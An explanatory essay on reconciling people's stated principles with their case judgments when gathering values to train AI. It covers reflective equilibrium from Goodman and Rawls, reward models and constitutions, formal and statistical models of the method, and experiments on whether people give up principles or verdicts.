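# Reconciling people's principles with their case judgments when gathering values to train AI

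## What does it mean to reconcile principles with case judgments, and why do it when gathering training values?

Companies train AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, partly on what people say about right and wrong, or about better and worse answers. People express these views as principles or as case judgments. A principle is a general statement of what is right or preferable, meant to cover many cases. A case judgment is a verdict on one described situation or one pair of options. A person's principles and case judgments can contradict each other, and reconciling them means changing one or the other until they agree. Moral philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act on human intentions and values, have begun to use the idea in elicitation, meaning any procedure for getting people to state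 values, principles or judgments in usable form.

Suppose a respondent tells a researcher that an AI assistant should never withhold relevant information. Later, the researcher describes a case in which a man calls and asks for his ex-partner's current address, which the assistant can look up. The respondent says the assistant should not give it to him. If the address counts as relevant information and refusing counts as withholding it, her judgment conflicts with her principle.

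She can change the verdict and accept that the assistant should hand over the address. That keeps the principle intact, but she gives up a judgment she may be surer of than she ever was of the principle. She can drop the principle, but then she also loses the guidance it gave in other cases, such as when a patient asks about a drug's side effects. She can add an exception, so that the principle becomes "never withhold relevant information unless disclosing it would put someone else at risk." She then has to test the exception too (what if the caller has a court order to see his children?), and after enough exceptions the principle is little more than a list of verdicts. Insisting that an address isn't really "relevant information" also amends the principle, though less openly. Or she can leave the conflict unresolved and admit that both answers still seem right to her. That is a respectable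 position for a person, but it is awkward for training, because the finished model will either give out addresses or refuse, and somebody or something other than the respondent will have decided which.

### Reflective equilibrium

Nelson Goodman described the basic idea in 1955, for logic, not ethics. In *The New Riddle of Induction*, a lecture in his book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, he argued that a deduction is justified by conforming to valid rules of inference, and that the rules are valid because they conform to the particular inferences people actually make and accept. Goodman granted that this is circular, but called the circle a virtuous one. When a rule yields an inference we refuse to accept, we amend the rule, and when an inference breaks a rule we refuse to amend, we give up the inference. Goodman's account does not settle whether the respondent should give up her principle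 or her verdict. That depends on which she is less willing to give up, and she may only find out when she sees the two together.

John Rawls had already tried something similar for ethics in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). He looked for principles that any competent person could deliberately apply to a set of cases and reach, in each one, the verdict that competent moral judges had reached without them. The name "reflective equilibrium" came twenty years later, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971; revised edition, Rawls 1999). There Rawls derives principles of justice from an imagined agreement among people who do not know their own place in society. If these principles clash with our judgments, we can revise either the description of the imagined situation or the judgments. Rawls assumes that by "going back and forth" we eventually find a description whose principles match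 our judgments as corrected along the way. He calls this state an equilibrium because principles and judgments coincide, and reflective because we know which principles our judgments conform to and where those principles come from. Even the judgments he is most confident of, such as that religious intolerance is unjust, are only "provisional fixed points". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes the method as adjusting principles and judgments to each other in the light of relevant argument and theory.

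Agreement in this sense requires more than consistency. Norman Daniels, in his earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, treats consistency as a weak requirement and adds that some of the beliefs should support or explain others. The respondent who drops her principle and keeps her verdict becomes consistent, but she can no longer explain why the assistant should refuse. A researcher who only counts contradictions will give her the same score as someone who found an exception that explains the verdict.

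Rawls does not let every verdict into the process. He admits considered judgments, which people make when they have the ability, the opportunity and the desire to decide correctly. He would set aside verdicts that people give hesitantly, or when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. His list of 1951 was stricter, with seven tests:

- the judge is safe from the foreseeable consequences of the verdict
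- the judge gains nothing from it
- the case is an actual conflict of interests, which excludes hypothetical cases
- a careful inquiry into the facts has come first, and everyone concerned has had a fair chance to speak
- the judge feels certain
- competent judges give the same verdict on similar cases at other times and places
- the judge does not reach the verdict by consciously applying ethical principles.

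Very little AI training data would pass these tests. The address case is invented, and a person who compares two chatbot replies normally hasn't heard from anyone the replies would affect. For anyone designing an elicitation procedure, the ban on consciously applied principles is probably the test that matters most. Rawls included it to avoid circularity, because nobody can fairly test a principle against verdicts that people reached by applying it. A rater who works from written guidelines supplies such verdicts, and so may a respondent who has just endorsed "never withhold relevant information" and still has it in mind when she hears about the caller.

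Philosophers disagree about how many judgments to filter out before reflection begins. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports Joseph Raz's objection that low confidence in a judgment makes it likely to be rejected during reflection but gives no reason to exclude it from the start.

How widely a person should reflect is also a choice. In a narrow reflective equilibrium, she considers only principles that more or less fit what she already thinks, and smooths out the irregularities. Holmgren, in *The Wide and Narrow of Reflective Equilibrium* (1989), gives Daniels's definition of this as an ordered pair of the considered moral judgments a person accepts at a given time and a set of principles that organizes them economically. In a wide reflective equilibrium, she also considers relevant background theories, moral and non-moral, and every principle she might plausibly come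 to accept, with the arguments for and against it, so her views may shift radically. Rawls doubted that anyone could complete this process, since nobody can examine all the possible principles and arguments.

Narrow reflection can still surprise people. Daniels's example is medical rationing. Many people at first think that rationing treatment by age is as unacceptable as rationing it by race. Then they notice that everybody ages but nobody changes race, so a rule that treats age groups differently, applied over whole lifetimes, does not create inequalities between persons the way a racial rule would. Some come to accept age rationing under some conditions. In the address case, narrow reflection might stop at the exception for people at risk. In wide reflection, the respondent would also consider what privacy is for, how abusive ex-partners find people, and that an assistant often cannot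 check who is calling. The respondent might then give up the idea that an assistant should disclose by default.

Daniels argued for the wide version in *Wide reflective equilibrium and theory acceptance in ethics* (1979) because, if a moral theory consists only of judgments and principles that account for them, nobody can justify it without giving the judgments a privileged status. Principles fitted to prejudiced judgments will be prejudiced too. A survey of a few minutes will reach a narrow equilibrium at best, which seems to me a reason to be modest about what such surveys deliver. That reason applies whether or not anyone can state the method precisely enough to run it on a computer, and whether or not coherence justifies moral views at all.

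### What the two usual inputs to training leave out

Preference data are records of which of two or more model responses a person judged better. An annotator reads a prompt and two candidate responses and picks one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which is a model that computes a score for any response to any prompt. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, set out the usual formula. For a prompt x and responses y₁ and y₀, the reward model r gives the probability that an annotator prefers y₁ as

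P(y₁ preferred to y₀ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀) ),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50 percent, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The developers then train the language model to produce responses with high scores, while keeping it close to the version they started from. The whole procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback.

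Now suppose the respondent is an annotator. She sees the caller's request, one reply that gives the address and one polite refusal, and she picks the refusal. The record contains the request, the two replies and her choice, but not her reason, which might have been the ex-partner's safety, privacy law or just the refusal's tone. It also doesn't include her belief that an assistant should never withhold relevant information, so nobody can notice that her choice contradicts it.

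This leaves a lot of guesswork even in trivial cases. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from HelpSteer2, a dataset whose annotators also wrote down their reasons. A user types a nonsense sentence about a "flurk", and two replies both ask what the user means. The annotator preferred the longer reply because the shorter one sounded snarky and dismissive. An outsider who saw only the choice would naturally assume that the annotator preferred the extra detail. Bell and colleagues conclude that preference annotations underdetermine principles, because the same choice can rest on unrelated or even conflicting reasons.

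The other input is a constitution or specification, a document that describes how an AI model should behave and that developers use to train or assess it. One example is the constitution that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, cited in its January 2026 version by *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026). In the original technique, Constitutional AI (2022), a model criticizes and rewrites its own responses using written principles, and a model also replaces the annotator in choosing between two responses. According to Anthropic's public account, which Buyl and colleagues quote, the model draws one principle at each step rather than consulting the whole list. A model could therefore consider a request for an ex-partner's address under a principle about openness one time and a principle about privacy another, without anyone having decided which should take priority.

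People who contribute principles to such a document usually state them in the abstract. Participants in PRISM, which gathered survey answers and conversations with models, wrote the principles they wanted AI to follow before those conversations and separately from them. A participant could write "never withhold relevant information" without seeing the caller's case.

Bell and colleagues combine the two kinds of material in a constitution built partly from the reasons in HelpSteer2 and partly from the PRISM statements. They have good reason to use both, because the HelpSteer2 reasons focus mostly on direct and correct answers, while tone, fairness and safety come up far more often in PRISM. Annotators also have little occasion to mention rare dangers, or faults that developers have already trained out of a model, because these seldom appear in ordinary conversations. But the principles and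 the reasons come from different datasets, and software then groups similar statements and condenses them. This design was not built to find contradictions within one person's views, and it cannot reveal them.

Even when nobody records these conflicts, annotators still settle them one choice at a time. Buyl and colleagues call the room annotators have for this "alignment discretion" and report that annotators in two safety datasets frequently used it arbitrarily. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues that annotators who keep choosing helpfulness over a competing principle are in effect ranking helpfulness higher, even if the official list contains no ranking.

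Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that developers cannot rely on people's choices alone, because those choices may be mistaken and no amount of data about what people do can establish what an AI system ought to do. He looks instead for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection. But a person can endorse a principle without seeing what it implies. Reconciling principles with case judgments is useful because each can expose mistakes in the other.

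Several researchers have proposed this in general terms. *Unpacking the Ethical Value Alignment in Big Models* (2023) suggests alignment algorithms that combine a top-down list of principles with judgments about particular situations. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) interprets existing practice as a form of reflective equilibrium. It treats preference rankings and draft constitutional principles as the considered judgments, and repeated retraining as the back-and-forth adjustment. I think the comparison is loose in one important respect, because in reflective equilibrium people adjust their own views, whereas an annotator whose choice is outweighed during training normally never finds out.

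### What every procedure has to decide

Anyone who wants to do better than this has to make five choices, whether or not they notice making them.

- What to collect. A researcher can gather verdicts, principles, reasons or some combination, from the same people or from different ones, and in one order or another. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) proposes that people who deliberate about principles should also judge how to apply them in specific situations, including situations where the principles conflict.
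- Who detects a conflict. The respondent may notice it herself, or a researcher or a program may look for it. *Justice After Identity* (2026) suggests that language models could identify inconsistent judgments and generate counterexamples. Somebody still has to decide that an address is "relevant information", and a program that misreads her words will charge the respondent with a contradiction she does not hold.
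- What may be revised, and by whom. A procedure can hold the verdicts fixed and amend only principles, or the reverse, or leave both open. In a confrontation, the researcher shows the respondent that two of her answers conflict and lets her change either. If she removes the inconsistency, that is respondent revision. If the researcher or an algorithm removes it without asking her, that is analyst repair.
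- When revision stops. It could stop when no contradiction remains, when the respondent no longer wants to change anything, or when the time runs out. Rawls warned that an equilibrium need not be stable, because a new case can upset it.
- Whose revisions count. Rawls wrote that for the purposes of his book only the views of the reader and the author counted, which will hardly do for a model that millions of people use. The current Stanford entry describes three public versions of the method. People can each reach their own equilibrium and look for principles on which they converge; researchers can draw both judgments and theories from surveys or interviews; or philosophers can take case judgments from the public and do the revising themselves. A company that collects choices from many annotators and leaves the constitution to a few employees comes closest to the version in which philosophers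 do the revising, though without their obligation to explain why they overruled a judgment.

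## Can the method be stated precisely enough to run?

Rawls's "going back and forth" gives a respondent only a rough idea of what to do. It doesn't specify when to make an exception, or how many verdicts she may give up for a tidy principle. Some philosophers have doubted that the metaphors describe a definite method at all. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, answered them by writing a version that a computer can run.

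### A score for a set of views

The model starts from a fixed list of sentences about a topic, each paired with its negation, and a fixed record of which sentences follow from which. A person's commitments are the sentences she accepts, whether general or particular. She can't accept both a sentence and its negation, but her commitments can still contradict each other in ways that only inference would reveal. A theory is a consistent set of sentences from the same list that serve as principles, and its content is everything that follows from them.

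Every pairing of commitments C with a theory T gets a score, relative to the commitments C₀ that the person started with:

Z(C, T | C₀) = α_A · A(C, T) + α_S · S(T) + α_F · F(C | C₀)

The three weights α are non-negative and add up to 1. A, S and F each have the form 1 − x², where x measures a shortfall, so small shortfalls lower the value slightly and large ones lower it a lot.

- A is account, or how closely the commitments match what the theory implies. The model charges 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts, 1 for each commitment that the theory leaves open, and 0.3 for each implication that the person does not hold. The total, divided by the number of sentence pairs, is x.
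- S is systematicity. Here x is the number of principles minus one, divided by the number of sentences in the theory's content. A theory with a single principle therefore scores 1, however little follows from it. An empty theory scores 0.
- F is faithfulness. The model counts the starting commitments that the person has since reversed or dropped, and again divides by the number of sentence pairs. New commitments cost nothing.

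The procedure then alternates between picking the theory that gives the highest score with the current commitments and picking the commitments that give the highest score with the current theory. If several options tie for best, it keeps the current one if it is among them and otherwise picks one at random. It stops when neither the theory nor the commitments change.

### The address example in numbers

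Suppose the respondent says the assistant should tell a patient about a drug's side effects, tell a tenant about asbestos in the building, and refuse to give the caller his ex-partner's address. These three verdicts are her starting commitments, and "never withhold relevant information" is her starting theory. The list has four sentence pairs, one for the principle and one for each case. The principle implies disclosure in all three cases.

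If she keeps the principle and hands over the address, that one principle accounts for everything she believes. She has reversed one starting verdict, so faithfulness is 1 − (1/4)² = 0.9375. If she keeps the refusal and rejects the principle, faithfulness is perfect, but no other sentence on the list covers all her verdicts. Her theory is then just the three verdicts, which imply four sentences (themselves and the falsity of the principle), so systematicity is 1 − (2/4)² = 0.75. She can also keep both the principle and the refusal, but then her theory contradicts one of her commitments.

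Beisbart and colleagues use the first set of weights below in their examples (account 0.35, systematicity 0.55, faithfulness 0.10). The second set, chosen for contrast, is account 0.60, systematicity 0.05 and faithfulness 0.35.

| Outcome | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Score, first weights | Score, second weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the principle, give out the address | 1 | 1 | 0.9375 | **0.994** | 0.978 |
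| Keep the refusal, reject the principle | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.863 | **0.988** |
| Keep both | 0.9375 | 1 | 1 | 0.978 | 0.963 |

The respondent's answers are the same throughout, but the verdict is given up under the first weights and the principle under the second. No other combination of theory and commitments scores better in either column, and the step-by-step procedure reaches the best-scoring combination both times. Between the first two rows, the principle is given up only if faithfulness weighs more than four times as much as systematicity. That threshold depends on squaring the shortfalls. With plain 1 − x, it would be two times.

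We can add a fifth sentence pair to the list: "never withhold relevant information unless disclosing it would put someone else at risk." This one principle implies all three of her verdicts, so it gets a perfect score whatever the weights are. The model reaches this seemingly right result too easily, because it counts principles and ignores how complicated each one is. A principle with nine exceptions would score just as well. Beisbart and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest keeping complicated principles off the list, but then whoever draws up the list decides which exceptions the respondent gets to consider.

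The model also treats all commitments alike, however strongly a person holds them. For Goodman, when a principle and a judgment conflict, the person revises whichever they are more willing to give up. The model treats a respondent who would quit the survey rather than give out the address the same as one who clicked "refuse" without much conviction. Beisbart and colleagues left out strength of conviction to limit the number of adjustable quantities, and they say it would be easy to add.

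They leave open who should set the weights. The method itself might require particular weights, the weights might vary with the topic, or each person might choose her own. The choice matters a great deal for elicitation. A researcher who ran the model on someone's recorded answers and adopted the result would be doing analyst repair, and three weights the respondent never saw could determine the outcome.

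Some researchers don't think a runnable procedure is the right aim. In *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems*, Jonker, Cavalcante Siebert and Murukannaiah (2023) write that wide reflective equilibrium neither provides nor pretends to provide quasi-algorithmic procedures for moral decisions. They value it for the ideal that people make their justifications transparent to one another. The formal model doesn't refute them, since it represents the narrow version of the method and someone must first supply the sentences, inferences and weights.

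### Where the procedure ends up

The procedure always stops, as Beisbart and colleagues prove, because there are finitely many combinations of theory and commitments and no step lowers the score. It can stop short of the best combination, because each step changes only the theory or only the commitments, and it can reach a point where neither change alone raises the score. In 500 runs on a list of seven sentence pairs, with random starting commitments, 95 percent of the stopping points had the highest attainable score. Three quarters of those were also full equilibria, in which the theory implies all of the person's commitments and nothing else. When the researchers varied the weights at random instead, the figures were 88 and 65 percent.

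Those runs used one small, orderly set of inferences. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (Freivogel and Cacean 2024) tests four versions of the model on a much wider range of inputs. The model's behavior depended so heavily on the setup, including the weights and the length of the list, that the paper draws no general conclusion about which version performs best. Full equilibria were fairly uncommon overall. In the versions that use plain 1 − x, a researcher largely decides in advance whether a conflict can remain by choosing whether faithfulness or account gets more weight. If faithfulness does, the best-scoring state keeps every starting commitment, including contradictions, whereas if account does, the theory and the commitments in that state match perfectly.

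The result also depends on the starting point and on chance. Simulations of the original model ran 13,000 randomly generated sets of inferences from two random starting points each. Of these 26,000 starts, 13,621 led to at least one full equilibrium, and about a quarter of those could lead to more than one, depending on how ties were broken. So the same person, with the same initial views and weights, can reach different equilibria.

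Two people agree even less often. Of 2,444 pairs of people in which each person had exactly one full equilibrium, 648 (27 percent) reached the same one. The share of pairs whose views could be combined without contradiction, a weaker kind of agreement, rose from 7 percent at the start to 31 percent at the end. Reflection also removed a lot of variety. Simulations that began from all 2,186 possible sets of commitments on a list of seven sentences and their negations typically ended in about 22 different full equilibria. But in all 30 sets of inferences examined this way, every sentence on the list belonged to some full equilibrium and its negation to another, so suitable starting commitments could lead to either answer on any question.

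Random starting points probably make people look more divided than they are, since real respondents share many convictions. But real moral topics involve far more than seven sentences, which leaves more room for ties and for separate paths.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a rival model that more closely resembles a survey, where a person sees cases one after another. A case is a string of yes-or-no features. A principle is a central example plus a tolerance, which is the number of features in which another case may differ from the example and still fall under the principle. Each simulated person (an "agent") sorts the incoming cases by her principle until her intuition about one conflicts with it. She can then suppress the intuition, move the central example, change the tolerance, or put the case aside for later. She cannot reopen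 cases she has already sorted.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter made these rules permissive enough to guarantee that every agent reaches an equilibrium. Communities of ten agents who reflected separately still rarely reached a shared one. Giving all ten the same starting principle, intuitions, order of cases and habits for handling conflict helped, but agents could diverge even when they had a lot in common. The researchers attribute this to the choice an agent makes at each conflict, since an early decision to amend the principle rather than suppress the intuition limits what the agent can do later. They conclude that real communities that reach agreement probably do so with the help of interaction, which their agents lacked. This is discouraging for anyone collecting values from annotators who work in isolation.

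Full agreement may be unnecessary, however. Lohse (2023), in *Overlapping consensus in pluralist societies*, uses the formal model to study a more modest goal taken from Rawls, in which citizens keep their different moral doctrines but each has good reason to accept the same political conception of justice. An AI developer could likewise aim for agreement on what the AI should do when the ex-partner calls, without requiring people to agree on the reasons.

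### Networks and statistics instead of back-and-forth

The philosopher Paul Thagard's theory of coherence treats every belief as an element in a network, instead of using alternating steps. Elements that support each other have a positive link, elements that clash have a negative one, and every link has a weight. The task is to sort the elements into accepted and rejected. A positive link's weight counts toward the total if both its elements are on the same side, and a negative link's weight counts if they are on opposite sides. The most coherent sorting has the greatest total weight. This is coherence as constraint satisfaction, because each link is a constraint that a sorting can satisfy or violate. A judgment with some credibility of its own can get an additional link to a special element that every sorting must accept.

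Suppose the respondent is certain of her disclosure verdicts about the patient and the tenant, so that only the principle and the refusal are in question. Suppose also that the principle has a positive link of weight 1 to each of those verdicts and a negative link of weight 3 to the refusal. Accepting both the principle and the refusal loses a weight of 3, rejecting only the principle loses 2, and rejecting only the refusal loses whatever weight her confidence in it has. If that weight is 1, the method rejects the refusal, and if it is 3, the method rejects the principle. How firmly she holds the refusal now affects the result, as Goodman would have wanted, but somebody has to turn that firmness into a number.

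Beisbart and colleagues object that Thagard formalizes coherence without separating commitments from theories, and so leaves out how one is adjusted to the other. Jonker and colleagues report that Yilmaz and co-workers nonetheless based a design for an artificial ethical advisor on Thagard's approach, to manage several principles in different contexts.

Under a proposal published in the philosophy journal *Synthese* in 2024, researchers run survey experiments and choose between principles by the Akaike Information Criterion, a standard statistical measure for comparing models of the same data. The criterion is

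AIC = 2k − 2 ln L,

where k is the number of quantities that the analyst estimates from the data and L is the probability of the observed answers under the best-fitting version of the model. The lowest value wins. A more complicated principle has to fit the answers enough better to pay for its extra parameters. This plays the part of the trade-off between account and systematicity, but with a fixed exchange rate.

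Suppose 100 people judge the patient and the caller. Ninety-five would tell the patient about the side effects, and 80 would refuse to give the caller the address. To calculate AIC, we assume that respondents depart from each principle's predictions at some constant rate. "Never withhold relevant information" predicts 115 of the 200 answers correctly and has an AIC of about 275. Adding the exception for people at risk raises the number of correct predictions to 175 and lowers the AIC to about 155, even if the exception counts as an additional parameter, so AIC strongly favors including it. With 10,000 people answering in the same proportions, the improvement in fit would be a hundred times larger, but the penalty for the exception would still be 2. In large surveys, AIC would therefore favor even exceptions that improve the fit only slightly.

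This calculation counts the 20 people who would give out the address toward an error rate, along with anyone who misread the question. Nobody asks the 20 for their reasons or shows them the winning principle. The analyst could add a second group with its own principle, but this would improve the score only if enough people dissented in the same pattern to outweigh the penalty for the extra parameters. A single dissenter would count as noise even if they had noticed something the other 99 missed, such as a court order that entitles the caller to the address.

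## When a principle and a choice conflict, which do people give up?

In the formal model, three weights determine whether the respondent gives up "never withhold relevant information" or her refusal to hand over the address. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have given people the same kind of choice in experiments about dividing income, population size and gambling. People more often give up a moral principle than the verdict it conflicts with, but they more often change the verdict when the principle is a rule for gambling consistently.

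### How well stated principles predict verdicts

Conflicts are easy to find, because people's principles predict their verdicts rather poorly. Lombrozo (2009), in *The Role of Moral Commitments in Moral Judgment*, asked 336 people, mostly Berkeley undergraduates, about lying, stealing, murder, torture, assassination and forced sterilization. Participants said whether each act is never permissible, permissible if it does more good than harm, or obligatory if it does more good than harm. The more often they chose an answer that depended on the outcome, the higher their "consequentialism" score.

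The same people also rated, on a scale from 1 to 6, how permissible it was to act in one or both of two emergencies. In one, a passenger can divert a runaway train from a track with five people to a track with one. In the other, a bystander can stop the train by pushing a large man off a footbridge. Participants with higher scores found each act somewhat more permissible, but the correlations ranged only from 0.17 to 0.36, so stated principles accounted for 3 to 13 percent of the variation in the ratings. The answer about murder, the most relevant of the six, predicted the ratings less well than the overall score did.

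The order in which participants stated their principles and rated the emergencies made no difference. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who shares Rawls's worry about verdicts that people reach by applying a principle, although Lombrozo put an unrelated task between the two.

The principles did have some influence when people saw both emergencies together. On average, people who saw only one case rated diverting the train 2.0 points more permissible than pushing the man. Among people who saw both, the gap was 1.6 points. Only the more consequentialist half of the participants moved their ratings closer together, which Lombrozo takes as evidence that principles partly shape judgments. But most of these participants still distinguished between the cases, although both acts kill one person to save five.

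### Five principles for dividing income

The most detailed evidence on what people do when shown a conflict comes from Andersson, Lambrecht and Miettinen (2023), in *Personal and societal conflict of distributive principles and preferences*. They recruited 2,295 UK residents online and randomly assigned each of them one of five principles for comparing two "programs", which are lists of incomes for ten strangers. Participants could subscribe to their principle, which meant letting it determine the choice between two programs they had not seen. They could also subscribe to its exact opposite, which served as a check on demand effects, people's tendency to agree with whatever a researcher seems to want.

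Participants then made eight choices, each between a program that satisfied the principle and one that satisfied its opposite. They had no money at stake, but any of their decisions could determine what ten real people received.

The researchers then confronted a random half of participants with any conflicts, up to three, between their choices and the principles they had subscribed to. The screen showed the principle, the pair of programs and the participant's choice. The participant could drop the principle, change the choice, do both or leave everything as it was. Andersson and colleagues call this the Socratic method.

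The table shows support for each principle before and after the confrontation among the 758 people from this half whom the researchers kept in the analysis. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

| Principle | Which program it prefers | Support before | Support after | Initial supporters who never dropped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rawlsian | The one with the higher lowest income | 49.7% | 9.8% | 20% |
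| Utilitarian | The one with the higher total income | 48.1% | 14.2% | 29% |
| Gini | The one with the smaller expected income gap between two random people, relative to average income | 27.7% | 4.7% | 17% |
| Efficient transfer | The one you can reach from the other just by moving income from richer to poorer people | 54.1% | 35.0% | 65% |
| Leaky-bucket transfer | The one in which the poorest of some group earns more, even if the total is smaller, while everyone outside the group gets the same | 40.5% | 12.8% | 32% |

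Of these people, 335 supported their principle at first, and 118 of them (35%) never dropped it. Some of the 118 had no conflict to resolve, so the share who kept their principle was even lower among supporters who faced a conflict. The exception is the efficient transfer principle, which most of its supporters kept. When they faced a conflict, they changed their choices more often than they dropped the principle.

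A supporter of the Rawlsian principle could easily face a case where their own judgment conflicts with it. Suppose program A pays the poorest person 1,000 and everyone else 1,100, while program B pays the poorest person 990 and everyone else 3,000. Under the principle, A is better because the poorest person gets more. Someone who cares about the poorest may well choose B, because the poorest person loses so little and the others gain so much.

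Andersson and colleagues conclude that when a principle and a choice conflicted, most participants thought they had been mistaken to endorse the principle, not to make the choice. They warn that researchers who ask only about principles may get a biased picture of what people want. They add that asking only about choices can also mislead, because a substantial number of participants corrected their choices.

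### How much of the fall comes from the design

Support for a principle could fall but not rise in this experiment, because Andersson and colleagues counted people as supporters afterwards only if they had subscribed to it at the start and never unsubscribed during the confrontation. Someone who dropped the Rawlsian principle in one conflict and kept it in the other two counted as having abandoned it. People who had declined a principle had no second chance to adopt it, even if all eight of their choices agreed with it.

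The effect of this counting rule can be large. Suppose every supporter of the Rawlsian principle faced three conflicts and dropped the principle in each with the same probability p, independently of the other two. For 80 percent to drop it at least once, we need

1 − (1 − p)³ = 0.80,

which makes p about 0.42. In that case, people would have kept the principle in 58 percent of the individual conflicts and the table would look just the same. Real decisions by the same person are not independent, so the true figure is probably higher than 42 percent. Andersson and colleagues also looked at the conflicts one by one, and found that people dropped the principle more often than they changed the choice for every principle except efficient transfer. The direction of the result therefore survives, but the fall from 49.7 to 9.8 percent exaggerates how readily people gave up the principle in any one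 conflict.

The meaning of "dropping" a principle matters even more. Participants could not amend a principle, so under this design the respondent in the address case could not add an exception for people at risk. Unsubscribing meant only that participants would rather make their own choices than have the principle applied every time. A person who thinks the lowest income should usually come first, but not when that means giving up too much else, has good reason to unsubscribe without having changed her mind.

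Many people in earlier research favored one of the missing amendments, a compromise that maximizes average income while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. Andersson and colleagues left such combinations out because they are complex and hard to define in general terms, but suggest testing them in future. Their utilitarian principle is also simplified, since it adds up incomes instead of well-being. A utilitarian who believes an extra pound does more good for a poor person than for a rich one should reject this principle in some of the cases.

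Many participants seem not to have understood what they were agreeing to. 653 of them, or 28 percent of the sample, accepted both a principle and its exact opposite, and Andersson and colleagues excluded them from parts of the analysis. The researchers infer that demand effects do not explain the support for the principles, because for four of the five principles, only 5 to 15 percent of participants accepted the opposite. But those rates must leave out the 653, because including them would put average acceptance of the opposites at 28 percent or more. Even among the remaining participants, the opposite of the Gini principle was about as popular as the principle itself.

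Andersson and colleagues also chose pairs of programs that were likely to provoke conflicts, and they describe the resulting inconsistency as an upper bound. Each principle had its own set of pairs, so the efficient transfer principle may have done well partly because its pairs were easier. They acknowledge that other pairs could produce more consistent choices, but still think this principle stands out.

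### Did confrontation reduce disagreement?

Disagreement about the principles fell, but this is nearly automatic when support drops from half to a tenth, because most people then agree on rejecting the principle. They had no chance to revise it.

The evidence on policy is more interesting because participants could move in either direction. At the end of the experiment, everyone rated six policy statements from 0 to 100. For the statement that a society should aim to equalize incomes, the standard deviation (how widely answers spread around the average) was 27.6 among participants the researchers had not confronted and 25.9 among those they had. Average support was similar (54.3 and 55.4). The confronted group's answers to the other five statements were also slightly less spread out, but none of those differences was statistically significant.

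The effect is small, and the statistical support for it is modest. The p-value for redistribution was 0.023, but a standard correction for testing six policies would require about 0.008. Among the 296 people with the Rawlsian principle, the spread fell for all six policies. Four of the falls were statistically significant, most clearly the one for basic income (from 31.7 to 26.3, p = 0.002). But this is one of five subgroups, and the researchers switched to this test after deciding that their preregistered test was unsuitable.

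Andersson and colleagues suggest that participants may have been moving toward reflective equilibrium. But caution would produce the same pattern, since people who have just learned that they contradicted themselves may avoid extreme answers on the next scale.

### Other moral principles

Schoenegger and Grodeck (2022), in *Concrete Over Abstract*, ran a similar test in population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. The 543 participants in their online experiment could endorse as many principles as they liked. They then judged hypothetical cases by deciding whether a society should stay as it was or change to have a different number of people or different levels of happiness. If a judgment conflicted with a principle they had endorsed, they could withdraw the principle, revise the judgment or keep both. They withdrew principles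 more often than they revised judgments.

Some of these conflicts depend on how one reads the principle. Andersson and colleagues point out that Schoenegger and Grodeck tested the Pareto principle with a change that makes one group much better off and another slightly worse off. Under the usual Pareto principle, a change that helps somebody and hurts nobody is an improvement, but the principle doesn't cover changes that help some and hurt others. A participant who accepts the change contradicts only a stricter principle that no change may make anyone worse off. Andersson and colleagues would not have counted this case as a conflict in their own experiment.

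A single case can weaken people's belief in a principle. In two psychology experiments published in 2015, participants considered a dilemma, and an overwhelming majority judged it inappropriate to take the action that would maximize utility. This judgment contradicted a utilitarian principle that they otherwise strongly endorsed. After thinking about the dilemma, they believed in the principle less, and the change was still there several hours later. These results don't show whether such changes last for weeks or affect what people do.

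We can infer only a limited amount from this result, because the experimenters had picked a case in which almost everyone reached the same verdict and almost nobody was tempted to give it up. It shows that a very strong counterexample can weaken support for a popular principle. Annotators who compare two chatbot replies will often have much weaker feelings about the case, so they may be less likely to give up their principles.

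### Rules for gambling

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) got nearly the opposite result in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, where they developed the procedure that Andersson and colleagues adapted. They studied the axioms of rational choice, the rules economists use to define consistent decisions. One axiom, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires that if you choose lasagna from a menu of lasagna, curry and soup, you still choose lasagna when the soup has run out. Another, transitivity, requires that if you choose A over B and B over C, you also choose A over C.

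Nielsen and Rehbeck presented six such axioms to 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, using colored circles to represent lotteries with prizes of up to $30. As in the income experiment, participants who selected an axiom agreed to have a choice made for them according to it. They also saw the opposite of each axiom, along with some meaningless rules that made the opposites harder to spot. About 85 percent selected the axioms, and about 10 percent selected the opposites.

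The participants then chose between actual lotteries. Nielsen and Rehbeck had taken many of these from earlier studies because people tend to break the axioms when choosing between them. Participants who had selected an axiom as one they wanted to follow still broke it 30 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who had not selected it, a difference that could be due to chance.

Afterwards, Nielsen and Rehbeck showed the participants each conflict and explained which choices would have followed the axiom. In 47 percent of the conflicts, participants changed their lottery choices to fit the axiom. They dropped the axiom and kept their choices in 13 percent, and left the inconsistency unresolved in 37 percent. So when participants resolved a conflict in one of the first two ways, they kept the axiom nearly four times out of five. Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the changed choices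 as mistakes by the participants' own standards.

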